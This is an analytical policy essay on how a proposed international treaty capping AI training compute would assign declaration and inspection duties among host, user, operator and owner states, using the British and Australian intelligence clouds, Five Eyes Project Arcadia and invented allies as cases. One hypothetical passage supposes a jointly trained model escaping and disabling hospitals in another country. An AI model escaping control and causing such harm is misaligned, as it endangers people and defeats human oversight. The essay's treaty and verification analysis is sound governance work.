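*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a shorter text written two years earlier, also sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP but treats intelligence work differently. Article II requires parties to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the limit. An agency that had never trained a model would break this rule by running one that somebody else had trained above the limit.

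Miotti's limit could cover much of what the British and Australian agencies seem to want. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are over the limit, and today's leading models are further above it. Their proposal would let agencies keep running existing models as long as inspectors could check the chips.

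Miotti's rule on declarations is looser. Each party must report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The text does not define a large concentration, so 1,000 chips might or might not qualify. It also does not specify whether a party must report hardware on its territory, hardware its agencies use or hardware its companies own. The surrounding clauses suggest territory, since parties recognise the need for a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate "within their borders". But another article makes each party regulate developers who work "under said State Party's jurisdiction", and Miotti does not define jurisdiction either.

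Miotti defines FLOP as operations with 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a government could argue that most of its training did not count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Softer checks for intelligence sites

Neither draft exempts intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues expect agencies and armed forces to resist monitoring, and Article VII lets the technical body adapt its methods to a site's sensitivity. A secret site might have more automated checks, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and tighter security during those visits. The agency would still have to show that it was not using the chips for prohibited training. If the technical body could not get enough assurance of this, the agency would have to switch the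 chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this compromise as unfair special treatment. The compromise also doesn't cover training runs. Article IV still requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present to approve a run above 10^22 FLOP, even at the most secret site. The technical body can make exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, but the United States and China can each veto an exception.

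Under one possible Article VII check, the operator of a cluster would declare the cluster's workloads, which would be awkward when a company runs the cloud. AWS will reportedly run the Australian cloud, so it might have to describe ASD's secret work. In Britain, Amazon reportedly cannot see the information on the platform, so it would depend on the agencies for most of what it declared.

A method from Scher and Thiergart might suit these agencies better. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model and send out text, but the slow connections would stop the groups from training a large model together, which requires exchanging far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the agency's code.

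The method works better with high limits than with the ones in the draft agreement. A single group of 128 H100s running at 50% of its peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than two days and 10^24 in about six months. Slow connections would therefore prevent very large runs, but not every run that an agency would have to report.

Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules governments might want to verify, and look for verification methods that would keep models, data and code confidential. But a cluster of 1,000 chips would be below the scale they had in mind. Scher and Thiergart explain that a treaty might have to include smaller sites anyway, because a state could cheat by spreading a training run over several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

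If other states suspected a hidden run, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The state where the site stands would have 24 hours to grant access, so Britain and Australia would each open their own cloud. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an ally's cloud even if it had no duty to declare that cloud, and China could likewise protect its own partners.

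Employees could also report violations. The draft protects contractors and public officials who do so in good faith, and bars governments from prosecuting them.

### Agreements that leave intelligence work out

Agreements that governments or companies have accepted require much less. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security activities only if they respect international law, but it excludes national defence altogether. Both of these clouds serve, or will serve, intelligence agencies and armed forces, so each could benefit from both provisions.

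The European Union's AI Act has a similar exclusion. As adopted in 2024, Article 2 leaves out AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, so a private contractor such as AWS can rely on the exclusion as well as an agency. If an agency lent the system to the police for ordinary investigations, the act could apply. The act does not bind Britain or Australia as states, but it would matter if an ally put a similar cloud in an EU country.

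The act does require companies to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that meet its test for systemic risk, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meet that test. The Commission may therefore already know about a commercial model that an agency installs on its cloud. But the notification comes from the model's developer and would not reveal the agency's use of the model or the number of chips.

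The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with technology companies on 29 September 2026, would help an inspector even less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

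Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed the accord, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies involved. Amazon was still absent on 3 December, when Reuters reported that the same six, with xAI now part of SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

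The one-page text had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed it. If Amazon joined later, it would have a duty to check its own AI, but the American government would still not have to tell any other state about the chips that AWS runs for Britain and Australia.

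## Who answers when several allies share one AI system?

The British and Australian contracts give each country's agencies a cloud in their own country, but allies can also build a system together. In 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, committed to Project Arcadia, a shared data and AI system for their armed forces. In a system like that, a single training run could use one government's data, another's model and a third's chips.

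### Project Arcadia

The Pentagon publicised the project in May 2026, after the five countries' military technology chiefs met in Washington. The Department of War's press release, *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026), describes a "binding commitment" to use Arcadia for AI and for the data that commanders rely on. The aim is to combine large amounts of information into one picture of the battlefield. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, the project was meant to bring the allies up to the attack speeds of the Iran war (*NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting*, Otago Daily Times, 2026).

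The best public account of Arcadia's design is in briefings that the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) released under the country's freedom of information law. Each country keeps its own defence systems, and Arcadia connects them through common standards "without loss of national control". Several of the countries reportedly asked for a shared layer like this on top of their own systems.

Some of Arcadia will be centralized, however. A memorandum of understanding sets out how the five governments will fund and govern the system, and creates a Cooperative Program Office that can deliver capabilities for all of them. If Arcadia only moved data between national systems, each government could declare its own machines, but it would be less clear who should declare chips the office bought for everyone.

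The governments appear to have signed the memorandum in May, according to News Wire's *NZ warned it would be cut off from Five Eyes without Arcadia* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. The Defence Force had not confirmed the date by 9 October. Governments usually treat a memorandum of understanding as a political commitment, not a treaty, and this one's text is not public, so the Pentagon's word "binding" may have no legal meaning.

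In April, New Zealand's Defence Force put its capital costs so far at NZ$3.3 million and did not yet know how the remaining costs would be spread. It planned to bid for more money in December 2026, and News Wire reports the build should take six years.

Officials also warned in the briefings that New Zealand would be "effectively cut off" from future exchanges of information with its partners if it stayed out. They were arguing for joining, so they had a reason to make the alternative look bad. Defence Minister Chris Penk's office said that each nation's "sovereign requirements" would be maintained, and the Defence Force said that partners would have more control over what they shared. The warning and the assurances can both be true, because a country may control all its own data and still lose a great deal by leaving.

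Outside analysts interviewed for the Otago Daily Times article *DoW AI war project info ‘delusional’* disagreed about how much the project matters. Paul Buchanan, a former consultant to American intelligence, saw it as another attempt to make allied systems work together, now with AI added, and called the summit "nothing of significance". Robert Patman, who teaches international relations at the University of Otago, worried that the United States would use Arcadia to gather support for its own dominance. The Defence Force told the newspaper that it would play a "full role" but declined to say which tools it would use.

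iTnews found that Australia has disclosed even less, although its defence department's chief information officer took over as host of the next summit, due in Sydney in November 2026. No public report of that meeting was known by early December.

Arcadia is a military system, separate from the intelligence agencies' clouds in Britain and Australia. New Zealand's main intelligence agencies referred questions about it to the Defence Force. The separation is not complete, since the New Zealand briefings list intelligence staff among Arcadia's future users. In October 2024, a top-secret cloud for all five countries was still a distant goal, according to Breaking Defense's *Five Eyes officials say they want a shared Top Secret cloud, someday* (2024). *From planning to action* (2026), from Canada's Department of National Defence, describes a November 2025 summit in Ottawa where the five countries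 discussed how to provide cloud services. Neither the Pentagon's announcement nor the New Zealand briefings name a cloud supplier, so there is no public evidence that AWS has the work.

### Three allies and one training run

Suppose Arvia, Belmark and Corland build a joint system. Arvia supplies training text, including intercepted messages. Corland supplies a model, and Belmark supplies 10,000 H100s that belong to its defence ministry. They train the model further for 90 days, using about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the limit in the invented treaty.

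Each government answers for what its own agencies do. It may also have to answer for what its allies do with its contribution, depending on who ran the training and what the others knew:

| What happened | Rule | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belmark ran the training, and its allies did not know how large it was | Ordinary attribution | Belmark |
| Belmark ran it, and Corland knowingly helped | Article 16 | Belmark for the run, Corland for its help |
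| Corland directed and controlled Belmark's conduct | Article 17 | Both for the run |
| All three ran it together | Article 47 | Each of the three for the run |

The articles in the table are from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself have broken the law by committing it.

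Responsibility would often depend on what each ally knew. If Arvia's intelligence service sends Belmark intercepts every day but does not know that Belmark is planning an oversized run, Arvia is not responsible under Article 16. Corland is in a weaker position if its engineers helped to plan the run, because they would have seen 10,000 chips and 90 days in the schedule and could have worked out the run's total compute.

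The commission's commentary adds that the helper must give its aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. The aid must contribute significantly to the act, though it need not be essential. Corland could argue that it wanted a better translation model and did not care how much computing Belmark used. Lawyers disagree about whether helping knowingly is enough or the helper must also share the wrongdoer's purpose.

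Knowledge is also hard to prove. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice used Article 16 as a guide when it considered whether Serbia was complicit in genocide. The court did not find Serbia complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the planned massacres when they supplied aid to the Bosnian Serb army. Intelligence services tell their staff only what they need for their own jobs, so an Arvian official who sends data may not know what Belmark does with it, and other states would struggle to prove that the official did know.

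Article 16 has another gap. If Corland had not joined the treaty, it would have no duty to limit training runs and could knowingly supply the model without breaking this rule. The treaty could still forbid Belmark from accepting such help from non-members.

Under Article 17, a state that both directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible for the act itself, again only if it knows the circumstances and is bound by the same obligation. The commission defines control as domination over the conduct, which is much more than oversight or influence. Direction means giving operational orders, so a suggestion is not enough.

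Few alliances give one state direction and control over another. Other states might have a case against Corland if it chose every job on the joint system and Belmark's staff had no power to refuse one. If Corland only threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Belmark ran the training, Belmark could still refuse, despite the consequences. Even a state that acts under another's direction and control normally remains responsible for its own acts, so Belmark could not escape responsibility by blaming Corland. The warning to New Zealand about Arcadia falls well short of direction and control, because it came from New Zealand's own officials and concerned a lawful decision to join.

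### When the allies act as one

The three governments might instead decide together to run the AI system and do so through a joint office. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. According to the International Law Commission, states can share responsibility in this way when they act jointly throughout an operation or through a common organ, such as an authority two countries set up to manage a border river. The injured state cannot collect more than its loss, and the article leaves open whether a state that pays can claim a share from the others.

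A claim of this kind has already involved three of the Five Eyes countries. Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru until it became independent in 1968. Nauru later sued Australia alone over land that phosphate mining had ruined. Australia objected that the International Court of Justice could not judge its conduct without also judging Britain's and New Zealand's. In 1992 the court let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Australia would have to pay for all of the damage or only part. Australia and Nauru settled the following year, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed to the cost.

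It is unclear whether Arcadia's Cooperative Program Office would be a common organ. The New Zealand Defence Force describes several tiers of governance in which nations participate, which suggests joint decisions. But it also mentions an American programme office that was working out the costs. If the Cooperative Program Office is a Pentagon branch with some allied staff, its decisions would look like American acts.

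A shared layer over national systems could also let allies jointly exceed a treaty's limits while each country stays under them. Suppose Arvia, Belmark and Corland each contribute a domestic site with 4,000 H100s. Each site is below the treaty's threshold of 5,000, so no country has to declare its site. If the allies link the sites and train a model for 60 days at 40% of peak performance, the run takes about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But each country's machines perform only about 8 × 10^24 of that, under the limit of 10^25.

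Training across distant sites is slower than training in one place, but the allies might accept that to keep the sites off the register. Each ally could claim that it had obeyed the treaty, and other parties could reply that the three had jointly conducted one large training run. That argument would be much easier to win if the treaty required parties to count linked sites together.

### The Guiding Principles of 2020

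Some international lawyers thought the commission's articles gave too little guidance when several states contribute to one harm. In 2020 they published their own proposals, the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, with joint military activities among the situations they had in mind. The principles build on existing law but sometimes interpret it in new ways.

The Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility would matter most if the joint system caused damage. Suppose the model escapes and disables hospitals in a fourth country, Dunmere. Nobody could divide the damage into parts caused by the data, the model and the chips. If all three allies had acted wrongfully and contributed to the damage, the principles might let Dunmere claim the full amount from Belmark alone, without first working out each ally's share. Belmark could then recover from Arvia and Corland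 under a right of recourse that the University of Amsterdam's *Presentation of the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility* sets out.

The principles would be much less useful for an undeclared data centre. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2019), an earlier version, define injury as material or non-material damage and exclude "legal injury", the mere violation of another state's rights. If the allies failed to declare a site and no damage followed, there would be no injury for which they could share responsibility. Any ally with a duty to declare the site would still have broken the treaty, but other states would have to rely on the treaty and the commission's articles.

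The principles bind no state, and other lawyers have criticised them. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a reply in the same journal, argues that they make the subject more complex than it is. *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility* (Chimni, 2020) attributes the principles' limitations to the drafters' approach. Chimni writes from a school of thought that examines how international law affects poorer countries. A court would probably start with the commission's articles and might never reach the principles.

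### An ally's secrets in a declaration

Even if the treaty clearly required Belmark to declare the joint system, Belmark might not feel free to do so. Intelligence services usually share information under the originator rule, which lawyers also call the control principle: the recipient may not pass the information on without the consent of the service that produced it.

A full declaration could break the rule in several ways. If the treaty required the training data, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, Belmark would have to hand over Arvia's intercepts. If inspectors wanted a copy of the model, Belmark would need Corland's consent, and possibly Arvia's too, because a model trained on intercepted messages can sometimes reproduce parts of them. In an alliance of five, any member whose data went into the model could refuse. An ally could also refuse as a favour to Belmark, to give it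 an excuse to hide the run.

The originator rule would probably not excuse Belmark in law. The other parties to the AI treaty never agreed to Belmark's arrangement with Arvia and Corland, so it cannot reduce Belmark's treaty obligations. But if Belmark honoured the treaty, its allies might stop sending it intelligence, and Belmark could easily fear losing that intelligence more than a formal finding of breach.

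A similar dispute reached the English courts when Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, sought publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about his treatment. The foreign secretary objected that the United States might respond by sharing less intelligence. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American court had already made findings about the mistreatment public. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order disclosure of sensitive information in such cases. An AI inspector would seldom have an earlier public disclosure to rely on.

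The Arcadia papers show a similar protection. New Zealand's law lets officials withhold what other countries have told them in confidence, and officials cited that ground, together with New Zealand's own security or international relations, for many of the deletions in the briefings. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) withheld 11 documents in full when it answered an earlier request about the five-nation summit.

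### Declaring quantities without content

A treaty could avoid much of this conflict by having states report quantities but not content, as the IAEA's rules for submarine fuel do. Belmark can count its chips and read its electricity meters without revealing an intercepted message or any part of Corland's model.

This works well if the treaty limits the number of chips, but less well if it limits training runs. Under a limit on training runs, the chip count alone would clear Belmark only if its site were too small to break the limit. A site with 300 H100s would need more than a year at full speed to reach 10^25 operations, so it would pass for any run of up to a year.

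For a larger site, each ally could report the quantity it knows best. Suppose that Arvia reports 10 trillion tokens of training text, Corland reports a model with 500 billion parameters, and Belmark reports how long its chips ran and how hard they worked. At six operations per parameter for each token, the first two numbers give:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Belmark's figures give about the same total. Inspectors could see that the run was over the limit without reading any of the text or code, and if one ally lied, its number would probably not fit the others. The formula is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Corland would have to report that smaller number. More seriously, three close allies could agree on false numbers beforehand, so inspectors would still want their own measurements, such as readings from power sensors at Belmark's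 site.

Allies may also regard the quantities as secret. The New Zealand Defence Force blacked out the Arcadia memorandum's lifespan and cost ceiling as well as technical details. Governments that will not publish what a system costs may not want to report how many chips it has, though a confidential report to inspectors would reveal much less than publication. The allies could settle this before building anything by agreeing in the memorandum that each may declare chip numbers, dates and computing totals without asking the others again.

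## Which rule would assign the duty best?

A treaty could give every duty to the host state, the user state, the operator's home state, or the state of whoever owns the chips, or it could divide the duties among several states. Dividing them works best in the cases below, but a simple rule under which the host state declares works nearly as well and has almost the same effect on the British and Australian clouds. No government has tried any of these rules on AI computing, so the comparison relies on working through cases.

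A good rule should do five things:

- count every chip exactly once
- put the duty on a state that can admit inspectors
- put it on a state that can know what the chips are running
- protect an ally's secrets
- be hard to escape by moving the work or changing a contract

### The host state declares

A host rule would count chips by territory, which should not produce duplicates because a chip can only be in one place. The host can send officials to the site, and it has authority over the building permits and the power supply. A new contract would not change which state is the host, because the building stays where it is. Britain and Australia both host and use their own clouds, so the rule would put the duty on the government that knows the workloads.

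The rule works less well when a foreign agency uses the site. Belmark can count the chips in Arvia's cloud but may not know what they are used for, and declaring them would reveal the size of an ally's secret system. Arvia could also escape the rule without moving any machines, by renting computing power in a country outside the treaty.

A few sites may have no obvious host. According to *Computing at Sea* (2026), a paper on floating and offshore data centres, a coastal state's authority over computing equipment in the water up to 200 nautical miles from shore is legally untested in most countries. A treaty could count the state that licenses such a site as its host.

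### The user state declares

The agency that orders a training run knows the run's purpose, and its state is already responsible for the run under the ordinary law of attribution. A user rule would make the same state declare the run. It would also cover an agency's work wherever it takes place, including on a public cloud or in another country.

Chips are much harder to count this way, because they can change users several times a day. Suppose ASD and GCHQ each use the same 1,000 chips for six hours a day, and private customers use them for the other twelve. If each agency declares every chip it uses, the chips are counted twice. If each declares chips in proportion to its hours of use, each reports 250 and the other 500 are left out.

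A user state also has no power to open a building in another country. And an agency that wanted to avoid the duty could ask an ally's agency to order the run.

### The operator's home state declares

A handful of companies run a large share of the world's data centres, and each should know what it has installed. Richardson and colleagues combine an estimate that 54% of computing capacity is in the United States with their own finding that American companies operate 48% of data centre value elsewhere:

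0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The US government might therefore have legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The figure is rough, but inspectors could get a lot of information from one government and a few companies.

The American government has also shown that it can act quickly through a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

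That episode also gives allies a good reason to oppose this rule. Washington would report the size of British and Australian intelligence clouds to a treaty body that might include China, and it could not let an inspector into either one. The rule would also miss sites that a government runs for itself. A company could avoid the rule by licensing its software to a local firm that ran the site, much as Microsoft planned to do with Bleu in France.

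American law may not be ready for the task either. The directive to Anthropic concerned models, not computing. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), American export rules still did not directly regulate access to cloud computing in July 2026, and a bill to give the government that power was before Congress.

### The owner of the chips declares

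AI chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers, so they leave a trail of sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15%. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to check an owner's declaration than a host's. The comparison somewhat overstates the owner rule's advantage, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and a government knows far more about buildings on its own soil than researchers do.

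Ownership is a poor guide to who controls the chips. The owner might be a bank that leases them to a cloud company and never sees them. The bank's state may not know what the chips run or be able to admit inspectors. If the owner sold the chips to a foreign company and leased them back, the duty would move to that company's country even though the chips stayed where they were.

The treaty would also have to specify whether a subsidiary's chips belong to its own state or its parent company's state. For the British and Australian clouds, it is not even public who owns the chips.

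### Dividing the duties

A divided rule gives each state the duty it is best placed to carry out. The host registers the hardware and admits inspectors, the user state answers for the workloads, and the operator's home state lets the company produce its records. Inspectors can then compare three sets of figures. If Belmark reports 10,000 chips but the company's records show computing hours that would require 15,000, someone has made a mistake or lied.

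A rule that divides the duty makes the treaty longer and gives states more opportunities to blame each other. They might disagree about which of them is the user, or each might wait for another to report first, so the rule needs a default.

| Who declares | Counts each chip once | Can admit inspectors | Can know the workload | Protects an ally's secrets | Hard to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
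| Host state | Yes | Yes | Only if it is also the user | Partly: it reveals the number of chips | Partly: the work can move abroad |
| User state | No | Only at home | Yes | Mostly, unless allies supplied data | No: an ally can order the run |
| Operator's home state | Mostly, but it misses government-run sites | Only at home | The amount of computing at best | No | No: a local firm can take over the site |
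| Owner's state | Yes, if ownership is clear | Only at home | Usually not | Partly: it reveals the number of chips | No: the owner can sell and lease back |
| Divided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, if enough states join |

The next table applies the rules to the two real clouds, the two cross-border variants, and the shared system in which Belmark's defence ministry owns the chips, Arvia supplies data and Corland supplies a model. The home-state column is based on the parent company's home state.

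| Case | Host | User | Operator's home state | Owner | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cloud | Britain | Britain | United States | Not public | Britain for chips, access and workloads; United States for records |
| Australian cloud | Australia | Australia | United States | Not public | Australia for chips, access and workloads; United States for records |
| Australian agency, AWS cloud in the United States | United States | Australia | United States | United States if AWS owns the chips | United States for chips, access and records; Australia for workloads |
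| American agency, AWS cloud in Australia | Australia | United States | United States | United States or Australia, depending on whether the parent or subsidiary counts | Australia for chips and access; United States for workloads and records |
| Shared system in Belmark | Belmark | All three allies, or whichever ordered the run | Nobody, as no company runs it | Belmark | Belmark for chips and access; all three for workloads unless they name one |

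For the two real clouds, the divided rule adds only the American duty over records to the host rule. If negotiators could not agree on anything complicated, they could start with the host rule and lose fairly little. The cross-border cases and the shared system are the reasons to include the extra clauses.

### A divided rule in six clauses

The clauses below are a sketch that uses the invented treaty's threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents. The right-hand column shows which parts come from existing treaties and published proposals and which are invented for illustration.

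| Draft clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Each party declares every site on its territory with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, whoever owns, runs or uses it. The entry names the user state and the operator's home state. Linked sites count as one, and if they are in several states, each declares its own part. | The Chemical Weapons Convention also goes by place. Scher and colleagues treat chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. Naming the other two states is invented. |
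| 2. The host admits inspectors. It lets a foreign agency use a declared site only after that agency's state has agreed in writing to inspections. | Arms treaties commonly require access, and the 1987 missile agreements settled it in writing. The condition on foreign agencies is invented. |
| 3. The user state declares large training runs and answers for every run on machines reserved for its agencies, whoever started it. If several states share the machines, each answers unless they have named one under clause 5. | The duty to report runs comes from Scher and colleagues. Answering for runs that somebody else started is invented, though the law of state responsibility allows special rules. |
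| 4. The operator's home state lets the company give inspectors records of chips installed, hours used and electricity drawn, and orders it to do so if it refuses. No party uses its secrecy laws to stop the company. | The types of record come from research on cloud companies. The duties on states are invented. |
| 5. Parties may transfer a duty between them by written agreement. The transfer binds other parties once they have received notice of it. | Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer safety duties to the operator's state in a similar way. Applying this to computing is invented. |
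| 6. If no state has accepted responsibility for a site's workloads within 30 days, the host has it. A host that cannot describe the workloads keeps the AI chips switched off. | Scher and colleagues would also switch off chips that inspectors cannot check. The default and its deadline are invented. |

Under the default, Belmark might have to answer for work it has never seen. But Belmark can prevent that by getting Arvia's signature before the chips arrive, while Belmark still has something Arvia wants. If the default fell on Arvia instead, Arvia could avoid it more easily, since outsiders might not know that Arvia was the user.

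Clause 3 is equally strict with Arvia, which would answer for a run that a company engineer started without permission. Inspectors would not have to prove who gave the order. The clause covers only machines reserved for the state's agencies, so a government that rents a few servers in a public cloud does not answer for what other customers run there.

### An inspection in Belmark

Suppose power readings suggest a large training run at Arvia's cloud, and the treaty's inspectorate decides to visit. The timetable here adapts the chemical weapons rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site to the six clauses.

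The inspectorate notifies Belmark and Arvia at the same time, naming the site and the inspectors, and each confirms receipt within an hour. The inspectorate also tells Corland, so that the company can prepare its records. Neither Belmark nor Arvia has to consent again, because Belmark accepted inspections when it joined the treaty and Arvia accepted them in writing before its service moved in. Corland has no say over entry because the building is in another country.

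Belmark's officials meet the inspectors at the airport and must get them to the site within 12 hours of their arrival. At the door, Arvia's officers take over as escorts because they know which rooms and screens hold secrets. The officers may watch everything the inspectors do but may not delay them. Staff then brief the inspectors about the site for at most three hours.

The inspectors choose racks at random, compare the serial numbers with Belmark's register, and ask a cleared company engineer to show that the machines work. These checks guard against the kind of fraud alleged in a 2026 American indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe. It accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and alleges that dummy servers with serial-number stickers replaced the missing equipment. It also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant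 from a local law firm during an inspection, so the inspectors in Belmark check the staff's identities against a list they received beforehand.

The company then produces records showing that 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Arvia has declared one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the treaty's limit and would have taken about 6.3 million chip-hours. The inspectors ask what the chips did for the other 15.3 million chip-hours.

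Arvia's officers reply that they were translating intercepted calls, which the treaty allows, and object to further questions. The head inspector can insist that a question is relevant and submit it in writing. If Arvia still refuses to answer, the inspectors record the refusal in their report.

Responsibility for a refusal depends on who caused it:

| What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Belmark's police turn the team back at the airport | Belmark |
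| Arvia's officers close a hall or refuse to explain a workload | Arvia, though Belmark must still try to secure access |
| The company withholds its records on its own initiative | Corland, if it does not order the company to comply |
| The company withholds its records because Arvia told it to | Arvia |

Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives Arvia's representatives its preliminary findings in writing. The representatives countersign to show that they have seen the findings, even if they disagree with them. The team has ten days to write its final report. Under the chemical weapons rules, doubts that the state cannot clear up go to the organisation's executive council.

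At the British cloud, Britain would receive the inspectors and escort them inside. It would answer for any refusal except one over the company's records, which the United States might have to answer for.

### The company as witness

An inspector who cannot see the agency's data may depend heavily on the cloud company's records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud companies as intermediaries and compares them to banks, which keep records and check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Under the proposal, cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large customers' computing, check what those customers report, and cut off those who break the rules.

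Heim and colleagues argued that the companies already had most of the information they needed. Billing records and basic technical data could probably show how much computing power a customer had used and whether it was training a model or running one. Finding out what data went into the training would require access to the customer's data and code.

They wrote while the American government was implementing a 2023 executive order that told cloud companies to report foreign customers' largest training runs. The government revoked that order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

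Ansari rates billing and usage records as ready to use, but each company's records cover only its own machines, and a customer can split work among several companies. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, as an intelligence agency might.

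Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each large customer's computing twice a year. A company that cannot measure how heavily the chips were used could estimate this from the hours it billed. But Avellar and Grunewald admit that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the chips' exporter or owner, who could falsify documents.

Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of what AI agents do, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, can attest that its records of commands were delivered. The signatures do not cover a model's inputs or outputs. An inspector might learn that a job started on Tuesday and that the log was intact, but not what the job was for.

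The company also has a motive to help its customer. Heim and colleagues worried about collusion when a cloud company has close financial ties to an AI developer, and a ten-year intelligence contract could create a similar incentive. In an air-gapped cloud, the only employees who can see the logs may owe their clearances to the customer's government. The company's records are therefore most useful as a check on other evidence, such as the host's electricity readings and the chipmaker's shipping records, because a false report would have to match figures the company did not control.

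### A rival that counts allied chips as American

China might accept the host rule for registering chips but still object to the totals, because counting by territory instead of by company would lower the American share from 76% to about 54%.

Russia is making a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia and the United States could not leave the British and French arsenals out of their talks on strategic stability (state news agency РИА Новости, *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности*, 2026). On 4 December a senior Russian senator, Alexei Meshkov, said that any future reductions should take account of the West's combined potential (Алешин, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*, 2026). The Soviet Union made much the same demand in the missile talks of the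 1980s.

Clause 1 would help a little, because each entry names three states. China could count every chip in American-run sites, and the United States could count only those on its own soil. Both would be using the same list, and neither would count a chip twice, so they would at least be arguing about the same chips.

They would still have to agree on what to limit. A ceiling for a whole alliance would answer China's objection, but Britain and Australia would then have to bargain with Washington over their shares. They might also be bound by a limit they had no part in negotiating.

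### Allies that refuse to declare anything

An intelligence agency may regard even the number of its chips as secret, so the treaty can make a declaration easier to accept by requiring less. Scher and Thiergart warn that a duty to report every data centre above about 5 megawatts could cover governments' classified networks, many of which may have no AI chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI. A duty that applied only to AI chips would not cover networks that have none.

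The route the information takes also matters. Heim and colleagues suggested that the United States could let its cloud companies report to the allied government where the customer is based. For the Australian cloud, AWS would give its figures to Canberra, which would pass them to the inspectorate. Australia would keep control of its own secrets, but the figures would be less useful to inspectors as an independent source, because Canberra could alter them. To check the figures, inspectors could ask AWS's parent company for its purchase records.

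Hardware might eventually reduce how much information must leave the site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that would record facts such as how much computing a training run used. A military data centre could stay air-gapped and send out only short statements of compliance that others could verify. A state could still do forbidden work in data centres without the devices.

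If allies refused even that, negotiators might be tempted to exempt a fixed number of chips for each state's intelligence services. The number would have to be small, because an agency with 5,000 exempt H100s running at 40% of peak would reach the treaty's limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. It could then break the limit several times a year without declaring anything.

### A state that stays out

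No rule can bind a state that has not joined the treaty, so the effect of a state staying out depends on which state it is. If Arvia, the user, stays out, Belmark can refuse to host Arvia's cloud unless Arvia consents in writing to inspections. If Corland, the company's home state, stays out, inspectors lose Corland's help with records. Belmark could make up for much of that loss by making the company's operating permit conditional on keeping a copy of the records at the site.

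The gap is much larger if the host does not join the treaty. Australia both hosts and uses its cloud, so if it did not join, only the American duty over records would remain. AWS could probably say how many chips it had shipped, but its staff in Australia would still be subject to Australian secrecy law.

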